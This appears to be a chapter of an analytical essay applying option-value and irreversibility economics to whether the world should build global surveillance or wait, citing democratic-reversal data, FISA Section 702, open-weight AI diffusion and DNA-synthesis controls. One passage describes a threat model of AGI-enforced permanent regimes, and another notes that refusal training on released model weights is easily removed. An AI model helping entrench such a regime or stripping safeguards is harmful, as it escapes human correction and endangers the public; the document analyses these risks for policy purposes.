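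Pindyck studies when to adopt a policy whose whole cost is sunk. In his numerical example, a pollutant currently does $20 of damage a year for every ton in the environment, and 2% of the stock decays each year. For $2 billion, a government can permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The damage per ton has no trend but varies randomly, with a volatility of 20% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. The government should adopt the policy only once the damage reaches $32 per ton, whereas the threshold under an ordinary cost-benefit test is $16. Adopting the policy at $20 would bring a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait.

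Greater uncertainty raises the threshold further, to almost $60 at a volatility of 40%. Making the pollution permanent lowers the threshold, but Pindyck's formula still puts it at about $21, twice the $10.67 of the ordinary test, so at $20 the government should wait. Cutting emissions gradually instead of all at once doesn't change the multiple. In this model, uncertainty is a reason to delay because the spending is sunk, while the permanence of the damage makes the policy more valuable at any given time.

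Other assumptions give different results. Saphores and Carr find no simple irreversibility effect when environmental uncertainty is small, because the two irreversibilities have opposing effects, but large uncertainty calls for cutting emissions immediately. None of these results is a general argument against early action, because learning is only one influence on how much to cut. Using a more recent model, Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023) find in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* that the risk of high long-term damages justifies stringent near-term cuts.

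### Epstein's condition

A country can emit any amount, so the planner needs to know whether later information becomes more or less useful as today's emissions rise. Comparing the value of information after acting with its value after waiting is no longer enough. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) provided the standard test, and *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) sets it out in a general form.

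Let a be today's emissions, b tomorrow's and x the unknown severity of the damage. Let p be the planner's beliefs about x, as a set of probabilities, when the time comes to choose b. If U is the total benefit over both periods, the best the planner can expect at that point is

J(a, p) = max over b of E[U(a, b, x)], using the probabilities p

For a high level of emissions a₁ and a lower level a₀, the difference J(a₁, p) − J(a₀, p) is the advantage of having emitted more, which depends on the planner's updated beliefs p. A planner who expects better information should emit less today if this difference is concave in p for every such pair, and more if it is convex.

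This is because information spreads beliefs out. A planner who now gives severe damage a 50% chance might expect a good study to move that estimate to either 10% or 90%. The two possible beliefs still average 50%, but the average of a concave function over two points is lower than its value midway between them. If the advantage of high emissions is concave in the planner's belief, the prospect of the study reduces the expected advantage. If it is convex, the prospect of the study increases it.

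The condition is often inconclusive. J is always convex in p, which means that information cannot make the planner worse off on average. But the difference between two convex functions may be convex, concave or neither. If it is neither, some kinds of information will justify lower emissions today and others will justify higher emissions.

Whether the irreversibility effect holds depends on how the two periods are connected. Suppose the benefits are separable, meaning that the total is the sum of one amount from today's choice and another from tomorrow's. If today's choice also puts no limit on tomorrow's, De Lara shows that the difference is a straight line in p, and the prospect of learning has no effect on today's choice. If developed land must stay developed, today's choice does limit tomorrow's, and Mäler proves that the irreversibility effect then holds even when the planner can develop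 any fraction of the land.

It can fail if the planner can also pay to undo some of the development. Mäler considers land that costs a fixed amount per acre to restore. Developing an extra acre today does no harm if the planner still wants it developed tomorrow. Otherwise, the harm grows with the value lost, up to the cost of restoring the acre. Because the harm has a floor and a ceiling, it is neither convex nor concave in the planner's beliefs, so no general rule about the direction of the effect follows. This complication does not arise when the choice is all-or-nothing and cannot be reversed.

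Greenhouse gases violate separability because the damage depends on total emissions from both periods. Emitting more today directly makes people worse off tomorrow and also restricts what they can do. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither version of Epstein's condition. They derive a different condition under which the irreversibility effect holds. But in the working-paper version, they adapted an empirical climate model and found that for most parameter values the prospect of learning justified smaller cuts in emissions today. The irreversibility in their analysis comes from the stock of gases, so a permanent stock does not guarantee that learning favors early action.

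Gollier and colleagues explain why by looking at attitudes to risk. In their model, people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the harm depends on how much has built up. Better information lets people adjust their later consumption to the real danger. They therefore expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back today. But their later exposure also becomes more variable, since they will consume heavily after reassuring news, and this gives them a reason to be careful now. The second effect is at least as strong as the first only if

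P ≥ 2A

A is absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, where v is the utility function for the second period. P is absolute prudence, −v‴/v″, which measures how much more people save when their future becomes more uncertain. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, as is commonly assumed, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c at consumption c, so the requirement reduces to γ ≤ 1. When γ is 1, learning has no effect. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100 and note that a value of around 30 would be needed to explain the high returns on shares. If γ is above 1 and there is no irreversibility constraint, the prospect of better information should increase consumption today.

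Even P ≥ 2A guarantees caution only for certain families of utility functions, or for risks that are small or have two possible outcomes. In those cases, adding an irreversibility constraint strengthens the caution. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, Gollier and colleagues compared no information with a signal that would move the odds between two damage levels from 50–50 to 70–30. The signal reduced initial consumption from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if people could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed. With γ = 2, the two effects worked against each other, and better information sometimes lowered and sometimes raised consumption.

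Later work is somewhat more favorable to the irreversibility effect. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) argue that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, including in some cases without separable benefits. They also find that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Standard utility functions use the same parameter for this unwillingness and for relative risk aversion, so the exception is consistent with Gollier and colleagues' result.

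### From climate to security

Each term in the climate problem has a rough counterpart in the choice between centralized security and decentralized defense. The comparison below extends the economists' work.

| Climate policy | Security |
|---|---|
| Stock of greenhouse gases | Proliferation so far |
| New emissions | Further proliferation during passive waiting |
| Natural decay of the gases | Dangerous materials and skills going out of use |
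| Unknown damage per ton | Unknown offense-defense balance |
| Sunk spending on emission cuts | A surveillance system that is hard to dismantle |
| Temporary emission cuts | An enforced pause |
| Last period in which cuts are worthwhile | Last period in which the option to centralize is worth using |

The row on temporary cuts gives some support to an enforced pause. Pindyck reports that in another of Kolstad's models, which included economic growth and learning, temporary reductions in emissions did better than permanent ones. A temporary measure slows the growth of the stock without committing society to controls it may not need. But this assumes that a government can impose and lift the measure at will.

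The climate analogy fits proliferation poorly in several ways. Nobody can count the people who could make a dangerous pathogen the way scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air. A single publication could also give a dangerous technique to everyone at once, whereas emissions accumulate gradually. Conditions like P ≥ 2A describe small adjustments to a gradual process, so they are a weaker guide to proliferation than the critical period is. Planners would need an equivalent of the algae, perhaps a steady fall in the skill and money required for some less dangerous task that uses the same methods.

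These models also lack a good counterpart to defense. In Pindyck's model, the damage per ton can fall as farmers find better techniques, but such improvements arrive by chance, whereas advocates of decentralized defense want people to make improvements deliberately.

Centralized security also differs from pollution control because surveillance leaves dangerous knowledge in place and is meant to stop people from using it, whereas cutting emissions keeps gas out of the air. Proliferation might therefore make centralization more expensive and less reliable for a long time before making it impossible. In the lake example, a moderate increase in the cost of acting later made learning a reason to wait, and only a large increase made it a reason to act immediately. Evidence that delay makes centralization harder is therefore not enough to show that learning favors centralizing now.

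Fisher and Narain's finding that sunk equipment matters more than a permanent stock of gases can't settle which irreversibility is more serious in security, because the sunk costs are different. An unnecessary scrubber on a power station wastes money and eventually wears out, whereas an unnecessary surveillance authority could use its powers to stay in place, and its harm would go beyond the cost of building it.

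For this choice, the correction term is the value of later information after centralizing minus its value after waiting. Both values are close to zero if nobody could dismantle a surveillance system and proliferation would soon make it pointless to build one. Both courses are then irreversible, so the prospect of learning more gives no reason to prefer either, and the planner has to compare their expected results on present evidence. If only one course is permanent, the prospect of learning more is a reason to choose the other. An enforced pause could preserve the value of later information by keeping both options open, but only for as long as someone can maintain the pause and is willing to end it.

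## How hard global surveillance would be to undo

Building a worldwide surveillance system early would be an expensive but correctable mistake if governments could take it down after finding that vaccines and air filters were enough. If nobody could take it down, the system would be like the dam in the economists' example, and the prospect of learning more would be a reason not to build it. Most of the disagreement is about cases between these two.

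### Impossible, expensive or uncertain

"Irreversible" can mean at least three things. A change may be impossible to undo, like the extinction of a species. It may be possible to undo, but only at great expense, like building a motorway through a city. Or people may be unable to tell whether they can undo it, however much they are willing to sacrifice, as when a country has let a dictator take power.

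These obstacles affect the value of later information differently. Let G be the gain from dismantling the surveillance system, which is negative if the world turns out to need it. If dismantling were free and certain to work, learning G would be worth

E[max(0, G)] − max(0, E[G])

If dismantling is impossible, learning G is worth nothing. If dismantling costs nothing to attempt but succeeds only with probability s, both terms are multiplied by s, so learning G is worth s times as much as before. If dismantling always works but costs c, G − c replaces G.

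In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that a global surveillance system is a mistake and that removing it would gain 100, and an 80% chance that removing it would lose 50. Removal loses 20 on average, so a planner who learned nothing more would keep the system. Learning the truth is worth 20 if removal is certain to work and yields the full gain. It is worth 10 if the process of removal subtracts 50 from the gain, and also 10 if removal yields the full gain but has only an even chance of working. The chance of failure matters more for worse mistakes, because it halves a gain of any size, while subtracting 50 takes away half of a gain of 100 but only a twentieth of a gain of 1,000. The chance of success may also be lowest where the system is most oppressive, which is where removing it would gain the most.

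A global surveillance system could close off many later choices, unlike acts that are irreversible only because time passes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein grants in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is irreversible in the latter sense, but he separates two more useful ideas. One is option value, the benefit of staying flexible. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) turns this idea into a rule for regulators: when they don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. An afternoon wasted in a meeting can't be recovered, but the meeting leaves nearly all later choices open, so there is little reason to pay for such an option.

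Sunstein's other idea is that some losses are unique in kind, so people might succeed in ending surveillance and still be unable to repair what it did. A minority religion could die out under constant monitoring, and copies of old recordings could survive the system that made them.

### Why surveillance might last

Bostrom suggests that governments could build intensive surveillance systems in advance and leave most of their capacity unused, because a threat might give only days of warning. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use the full system. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory home cameras that officials activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could use them against the public.

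Bostrom warns that global governance could also create a world order with a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

The argument that such a system would last has three premises:

- Surveillance would suppress opposition, because the authorities would notice any resistance before it could grow.
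- No outside rival could defeat the regime or offer its opponents refuge.
- Automation would reduce the regime's dependence on people who might refuse orders.

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). In his account, twentieth-century totalitarian governments rarely fell to revolts from below. War destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China changed course after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders took over. A world government would face no foreign armies, and its subjects would have no freer or richer country to compare with their own. If medicine also greatly extended rulers' lives, succession would no longer bring change. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more.

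Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do almost any mental work a person can, might do away with human succession. A dominant power would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and make every military and police robot obey that AGI. The power would store copies of the AGI in several places in case of attack. As the working versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that their goals had stayed the same. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

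Perfect enforcement would require an AI system that reliably keeps a fixed goal, and nobody yet knows how to build one. But Forethought's wider point is that a society can be stuck without perfect enforcement, if its rulers are able to change it but will never want to. Rulers might also be able to choose the values of later generations, and would then have little need for surveillance.

Forethought observes that outside interference could end even without a world government. If defense became strong enough, no state could overthrow another. A dictatorship could then last indefinitely, although people elsewhere would remain free. Some national surveillance states could therefore be harder to remove in a defense-dominant world.

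### Reversals within countries

The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg has the most systematic evidence on how often people reverse a turn toward autocracy. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses the institute's index of electoral democracy to identify periods of substantial decline since 1900. It counts a decline as reversed if a substantial recovery connected to it began within five years of the decline's end.

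One study found 98 reversals of democratic decline in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022. Reversals occurred in 48% of all episodes of decline, and in 70% of those in the last 30 years. The average reversal came about five years after the decline started, and 93% of reversals restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it. An update through 2023 found 102 reversals in 198 episodes, or 52%. Democracies that broke down completely recovered less often. V-Dem reports that 54% of those in the last 30 years recovered through a reversal.

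One of the reversals was in Zambia. Its government restricted freedom of assembly and expression in the 2010s, but in 2021 the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) argue in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that such recoveries are fragile, and Zambia is one of their examples. Hichilema's government has since prevented opposition parties from organizing and introduced a cybercrime law so intrusive that the US embassy warned American citizens about it.

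Bianchi and colleagues apply a stricter test, counting a recovery only if the country becomes a democracy again and stays at that level for at least five years. About 82% of recoveries before 1994 pass this test. Only two since then do, or roughly one in ten, and neither of those countries, Malawi and Mali, was still a democracy in the sixth year. Of the 68 reversals since 1900 that restored roughly the earlier level of democracy, 36 were in countries that were not democracies either before or afterwards. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) finds that only 18 countries are becoming more democratic, 10 of them after a recent decline.

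Two of the reasons Bianchi and colleagues give apply directly to surveillance. Repressive laws are hard to repeal while the old regime's appointees still hold key positions, as in Poland, where the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the government elected in 2023. New leaders also have reasons to keep the powers they inherit. A country that replaces its rulers can therefore count as a reversal even if it keeps all its surveillance cameras.

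Nord and colleagues' method leaves out some of the most durable dictatorships, such as North Korea and Eritrea, which cannot appear as reversals because they had so little democracy to lose. It also leaves out some dictatorships that eventually gave way. Ghana, for example, does not count because its move toward democracy in 1992 came more than a decade after the coup of 1981.

A global system would also rule out liberation by foreign armies, one of the ways countries have recovered, because no country would be outside it. The Netherlands is among the recoveries in the data because it regained its democracy after the Second World War, when foreign armies ended the German occupation.

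A global authority might have weaknesses that a national dictatorship does not. At first it would probably depend on many governments with their own armies, police and interests. Bostrom notes that while one country is still deciding whether to join an international agreement, another may change its mind. He treats this as an obstacle to creating global governance, but it could also make a new surveillance system easier to break up than a dictatorship. This weakness would disappear if the authority acquired its own forces, or if one superpower ran the system from the start.

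### What past surveillance states show

East Germany is the obvious example for people who think surveillance states eventually fall. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of about 16 million, yet the government collapsed within months. On this view, surveillance lets rulers identify their opponents but does not make the economy work or people loyal, and it may discourage officials from reporting bad news.

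All three premises of the persistence argument failed in East Germany. Opposition grew faster than the police could contain it. People escaped through Hungary after it opened its border with Austria, and West German television had long shown them a different way of life. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on October 9, the security forces held back, and the Soviet troops stationed in the country stayed in their barracks. Someone who expects global surveillance to last can therefore accept this history and reply that the conditions that ended the East German regime would be missing under a global one.

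Automation makes one of those conditions less likely. The Stasi had one employee for every 180 residents, which on a world scale would be about 44 million people. If software instead watched eight billion people and flagged one in 10,000 each day for a ten-minute review by an officer, about 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review every case. A regime could select a staff that small for loyalty, although each defection would matter more. It would still need people to make arrests, unless robots could do that too.

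Studies of China provide some evidence that surveillance technology works as a means of control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems with reports of protests. Officials bought more systems after unrest, and weather that usually favored protests led to fewer of them in places where officials had bought more. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu found that digital surveillance was associated with more arrests of political activists and fewer public goods. One would expect this if officials who can identify their opponents have less need to keep everyone else content.

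Neither study measures whether surveillance helps a government survive. Protests against China's Covid restrictions spread to many cities in November 2022 despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though it had other reasons to do so. The police used phone data to trace people who had taken part. The evidence supports only a weak form of the first premise, that surveillance makes organized opposition less common and more dangerous. There is no good evidence that it can prevent opposition altogether.

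### When surveillance laws expire

Democracies often try to keep surveillance powers temporary with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a prominent recent test. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Conditions for reversal are unusually good because opponents of the law can vote, publish and go to court. Congress passed it in 2008 and repeatedly renewed it before it lapsed for the first time on June 12, 2026.

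The surveillance did not stop, because orders issued under Section 702 stay in force until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A court had approved a new one-year certification in March, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Companies cannot simply refuse to cooperate. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, recounts that Yahoo tried to refuse when an earlier law lapsed in 2008, but the court ordered it to comply. Congress later strengthened the provision that keeps old orders valid.

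The agencies have also come to depend on the program. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), it had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). Before the lapse, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to restore the law before newly elected members arrived. As of November 18, legislators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defense bill.

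The sunset clause has still had some effect. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target after next March. The renewal debates also gave Congress a chance to impose limits, and in 2024 it wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025.

Some surveillance powers have ended outright. The National Security Agency used Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress banned this in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it, and let Section 215's expanded powers expire in 2020. But Snowden could flee to Hong Kong and then find refuge in Russia, whereas someone who exposed an abuse under a global system would have nowhere comparable to go.

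### Designing for reversal

Bostrom suggests that good design could make abuse less likely. Under what he calls "structured transparency", the system would run only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. For example, an inspector might learn that someone in a building was growing a dangerous pathogen without learning who had attended a political meeting next door. Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to such a system, but he leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.

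Limiting what officials can see does not by itself make a surveillance system easier to end. How easy it is to end depends on what happens when the parties that control it disagree. Suppose five independent bodies vote every year on whether to continue, and each has a 2% chance of voting to stop. If one vote to stop is enough to shut the system down, the chance of a shutdown is about 10% a year. If three are needed, the chance is less than 0.01%, and if all five are needed, it is about three in a billion. Dividing control among many parties can therefore make surveillance either fairly easy or almost impossible to end.

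The calculation assumes that the bodies decide independently. If one government gained control of all five, they would all vote to continue, and the safeguard would fail when people needed it. An easy shutdown is also dangerous if the world is offense-dominant, because a 10% yearly chance of losing protection would give an attacker who was willing to wait a good chance of success. In addition, any body that could stop the system alone could demand concessions for keeping it running.

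Expiry dates have similar limits. The experience with Section 702 suggests that a sunset clause should end existing orders along with the law that authorized them. For global surveillance, the clause would also have to require removing the equipment and records. Otherwise, a later government could restart the system quickly and cheaply. Removing both would make the expiry more credible, but it would also make the system slower to rebuild if a threat appeared.

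### The yearly chance of reversal

Suppose surveillance is a mistake that does the same amount of harm every year, and let r be the yearly chance that people end it. The probability that it is still in place after T years is (1 − r)^T. At a yearly discount rate of d, the possibility of reversal reduces the expected harm by a fraction of roughly r/(r + d). This fraction can be used in place of s, the probability of successful dismantling, to account for delay.

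The table uses a discount rate of 3%. In the last row, r is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and nobody knows which.

| Yearly chance of reversal | In place after 10 years | In place after 50 years | In place after 100 years | Share of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% | 77% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 3% |
| 10% or 0.1% | 67% | 48% | 45% | 40% |

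National cases give a rough starting point for estimating the yearly chance of reversal. If a reversal has about ten years in which to happen, Nord and colleagues' 48% corresponds to around 6% a year, and their 70% for recent decades to around 11%. If only one in ten recent reversals lasts, as Bianchi and colleagues' stricter test suggests, the 11% falls to below 1%. These conversions are crude, but a range from just under 1% to about 10% a year seems reasonable for a new system that still depends on the consent of many states. An established, highly automated system with no rivals has no precedent. Its chance of reversal could be 0.1% a year or much less, although the evidence doesn't justify treating it as zero.

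Even a well-founded estimate of r might overstate how useful reversal would be, because people could dismantle a system that the world needed, for instance after a long period without attacks had made it seem unnecessary. The value of later information depends on the chance of ending surveillance when it is a mistake, and an oppressive regime would work hardest to reduce that chance.

The last row of the table also shows why a planner should not replace the two possible values of r with their average. The average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and at a steady 5% a year the system would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. The true chance in this example is 45%, almost all of it from the possibility that r is 0.1%. If the system survives 30 years, the probability that r is 0.1% rises from 50% to 96%, and the expected chance of ending the system in the following year falls from about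 5% to 0.5%. A discovery that surveillance is unnecessary would therefore be far more useful in the first few years than a generation later.

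## How waiting can commit the world to proliferation

A society that puts off building global surveillance avoids the risk of being unable to dismantle it, but while it waits, people publish dangerous techniques, buy equipment and copy software. No later government can make them forget what they have learned or find every copy. If this goes far enough, the delay will have committed the world to living with proliferation, even though no one decided on it.

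The option to centralize is the ability to set up effective centralized security later. Like a stock option, it can expire. If it does, passive waiting will have been as irreversible as building the dam, and the time when people could have acted will have been a critical period.

### What expires

A government can still install cameras after proliferation, but the whole surveillance system then has to meet a higher standard. In an invented example, one in a million of the people able to carry out a catastrophic attack attempts one each year, and society will accept at most one successful attack a century.

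| People able to attack | Attempts per year | Share of attempts that security must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | None |
| 1 million | 1 | 99% |
| 100 million | 100 | 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 99.999% |

Surveillance would help in every row but the first, but at some point no authority could make it reliable enough. The option has then effectively expired, even if the cameras work and the police are on duty. Societies usually lose this option gradually, and one that missed the best moment might still prefer an unreliable system to none.

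Surveillance technology is also improving. Bostrom sees a faster and more robust trend toward states being able to monitor their own citizens than toward effective global governance. Waiting could make the option to centralize more valuable for a while, because a system built later would be cheaper and more accurate. The option expires only if dangerous capability spreads faster than surveillance improves.

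### Four ways to lose the option

The option can expire because knowledge becomes public, materials become common, people copy whole systems, or powerful groups come to depend on open access. Bostrom's "easy nukes" example mainly concerns the first two causes, and the other two extend his argument.

Knowledge is the hardest part of proliferation to reverse, and Bostrom points out that secrets become harder to keep as more people hold them. If 100 laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of publishing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. Courts may be unable to prevent publication. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

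The materials for a weapon can remain scarce long after the knowledge of how to build it is public, as plutonium and highly enriched uranium have. An authority that controls the materials can tolerate a great deal of public knowledge, unless someone finds a cheap way to make the materials or a design that works without them.

Copying an AI system can transfer knowledge and skill together, because a trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a copy works as well as the original. Cameras might be less useful against copied software than against people. Bostrom notes that officials in his High-tech Panopticon would not need to break encryption, because they could see whatever anyone typed. But that would not reveal what an AI agent was doing by itself on a computer in an empty room.

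Dependence on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is a political obstacle to restricting them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Industries can grow up around such models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describes China's AI developers as working in a heavily open-weight ecosystem. A government that tried to restrict open models after ten years of this would face opposition from companies, universities and perhaps its own agencies. It could still override them, but their dependence would make centralizing harder.

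How much each loss matters depends on what an attacker needs. An attacker who needs knowledge, materials and practical skill will fail if an authority can keep any one of them out of reach. If each has an independent, even chance of becoming uncontrollable within ten years, the chance of losing control of all three is one in eight. For an attack that needs only a copied program, the chance is one in two. Assuming independence may be too optimistic, though, because a capable AI model could provide both knowledge and skill and help its users find substitutes for scarce materials.

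### Bostrom's argument about lead time

Even someone who suspects that the urn contains a black ball might prefer to put off surveillance until a particular threat appears. Bostrom doubts that this would work. During the Cold War, the superpowers lived for decades in fear of nuclear annihilation. Scrapping most of their weapons would have reduced the danger and could have saved over ten trillion dollars, but they achieved only limited disarmament. A more dangerous technology might make states more willing to cooperate, but it might also give them stronger reasons to defect.

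Agreements are slow even when the stakes are obvious. Someone has to explain why an arrangement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate the terms and set up institutions to carry them out, and a few holdouts can delay this for decades. Bostrom expects that a surveillance system like the High-tech Panopticon would also take many years to build from the world's current starting point, on top of the time needed to win political support.

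The warning could be much shorter. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory published a paper last week, and a blogger looking for readers is now posting a way for anyone to use the result to cause mass destruction. Authorities might have to turn on intense social control within hours or days. The warning could even come too late to be useful. People might deny the danger until after protection had to be in place, or officials might be unable to explain it without spreading the dangerous idea. Bostrom thinks the public would support drastic measures after a few cities were destroyed, but without such clear evidence the will to act might never appear.

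Waiting for a warning works only if the warning comes early enough to build the system before the attack. A society must also finish the system before the option to centralize expires. If that option will expire in twelve years and the system takes ten years to build, the society has two years left to begin.

Building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused reduces B to the time it takes to switch the system on, but building it may be hard to reverse. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. If a frightened society would build surveillance anyway, waiting may only make the eventual system worse.

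The argument applies to decentralized defense as well as to surveillance. Air filters and vaccine factories also take years to install, so a warning of a few hours would be just as useless to someone relying on them. The need for lead time is therefore a clearer argument against waiting passively than for a global authority. The argument is strongest for sudden discoveries. Where a capability improves gradually and people can test each step, W might be months or years.

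### How fast AI capabilities spread

AI provides some of the best measurements of such a gradual process. Developers of closed models keep the weights on computers they control and let customers use the model over the internet, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run or modify them. The time between a closed model and an equally capable open one roughly indicates how long a capability stays under its developer's control.

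In hacking, open-weight models now trail closed models by about half a year. In mid-2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated corporate networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months.

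Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3. For capabilities in general, Epoch AI found that the delay averaged four months between January and May. The delay also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were eight to ten months behind on tests with private data and four to six months behind on public ones, which developers can prepare for more easily.

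These numbers do not show that open models have caught up with closed ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concluded that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI's simulated networks also lack active defenders. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI could not tell from its results whether open models would make similar jumps.

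Once a capability exists, falling costs spread it further. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a much faster fall than average. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and puts the average decline at about 47% per quarter.

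The rate of decline depends on the method and the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, and cites work in which the yearly decline was about 25-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only threefold on another. Even at the slower rates, costs fall quickly compared with the time it takes to build institutions. If a dangerous task would cost $10 million in computing today, the cost would fall to $5,000 in about three years at 13-fold a year, and in just under five years at fivefold. But the benchmarks consist of exam questions and games, and costs might fall more slowly for long tasks in the physical world.

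Cheaper computing also makes a capability harder to monitor. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced AI by a year or less. A state can monitor a few large data centers much more easily than millions of home computers.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

The developer of a closed model can look for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up all of these options permanently. People can copy the file, pass it on and run it on private machines. They can also remove the safeguards, since training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse. A developer who regrets a release can take down the download page, but the existing copies remain. Theft has the same effect, so keeping a model closed preserves the option to centralize only if the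 weights are secure.

Attackers can lose their advantage even if they keep access to a released model forever. A hacking model released in 2026 may be of little use against programs that developers have spent several years repairing with better models. The danger would then shrink over time, like a stock of greenhouse gas that slowly decays. A model that helped people make a pathogen could stay dangerous for longer, because defenders cannot update human immune systems as quickly as software. How much lasting risk a release commits the world to depends partly on how quickly defenders can make the capability obsolete.

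### Biological knowledge and DNA synthesis

In biology, much of the knowledge has already spread, but some of the materials can still be controlled. Scientists have published the genomes of many dangerous viruses, and no authority could now make them secret. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook University announced that they had made infectious poliovirus using its published sequence and mail-order DNA.

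Ordering DNA by mail is the step that a government can still supervise. Most researchers buy synthetic DNA from specialized companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and refuse suspicious orders. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this screening as a model for preventing the misuse of AI. Bostrom suggests going further by having a few closely monitored providers make DNA as a service, so that people cannot buy their own synthesis machines. He also suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories and better tracking of equipment.

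This option would shrink as more laboratories acquired their own machines, but probably gradually. A government could still license new machines, require manufacturers to build in screening, and control the chemicals the machines use up. Old machines also break down. Controls on DNA synthesis are therefore easier to introduce late than controls on a published genome. They are also much narrower than worldwide surveillance, and losing the chance to impose them might make worldwide surveillance look necessary.

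The need for practical skill is a further barrier. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempt to use anthrax as a weapon failed, in part because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. AI models might make such mistakes less common. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This does not show that novices would succeed. But if AI supplies the missing skill, preventing attacks will depend more on controlling access to DNA and other materials.

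### What slows the spread

In their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the idea that weapons cannot be un-invented. The American bomb designers they interviewed had learned much of what they knew through practice and from experienced colleagues, and could not fully write it down. If design work stopped and no new generation learned it, this tacit knowledge would die out, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it.

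History gives the argument some support. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies in the Manhattan Project, and British scientists had worked on the project themselves. Yet the Soviet Union took four years after the first American test to carry out its own, and Britain took seven. Both also had to produce the fissile material, so tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay.

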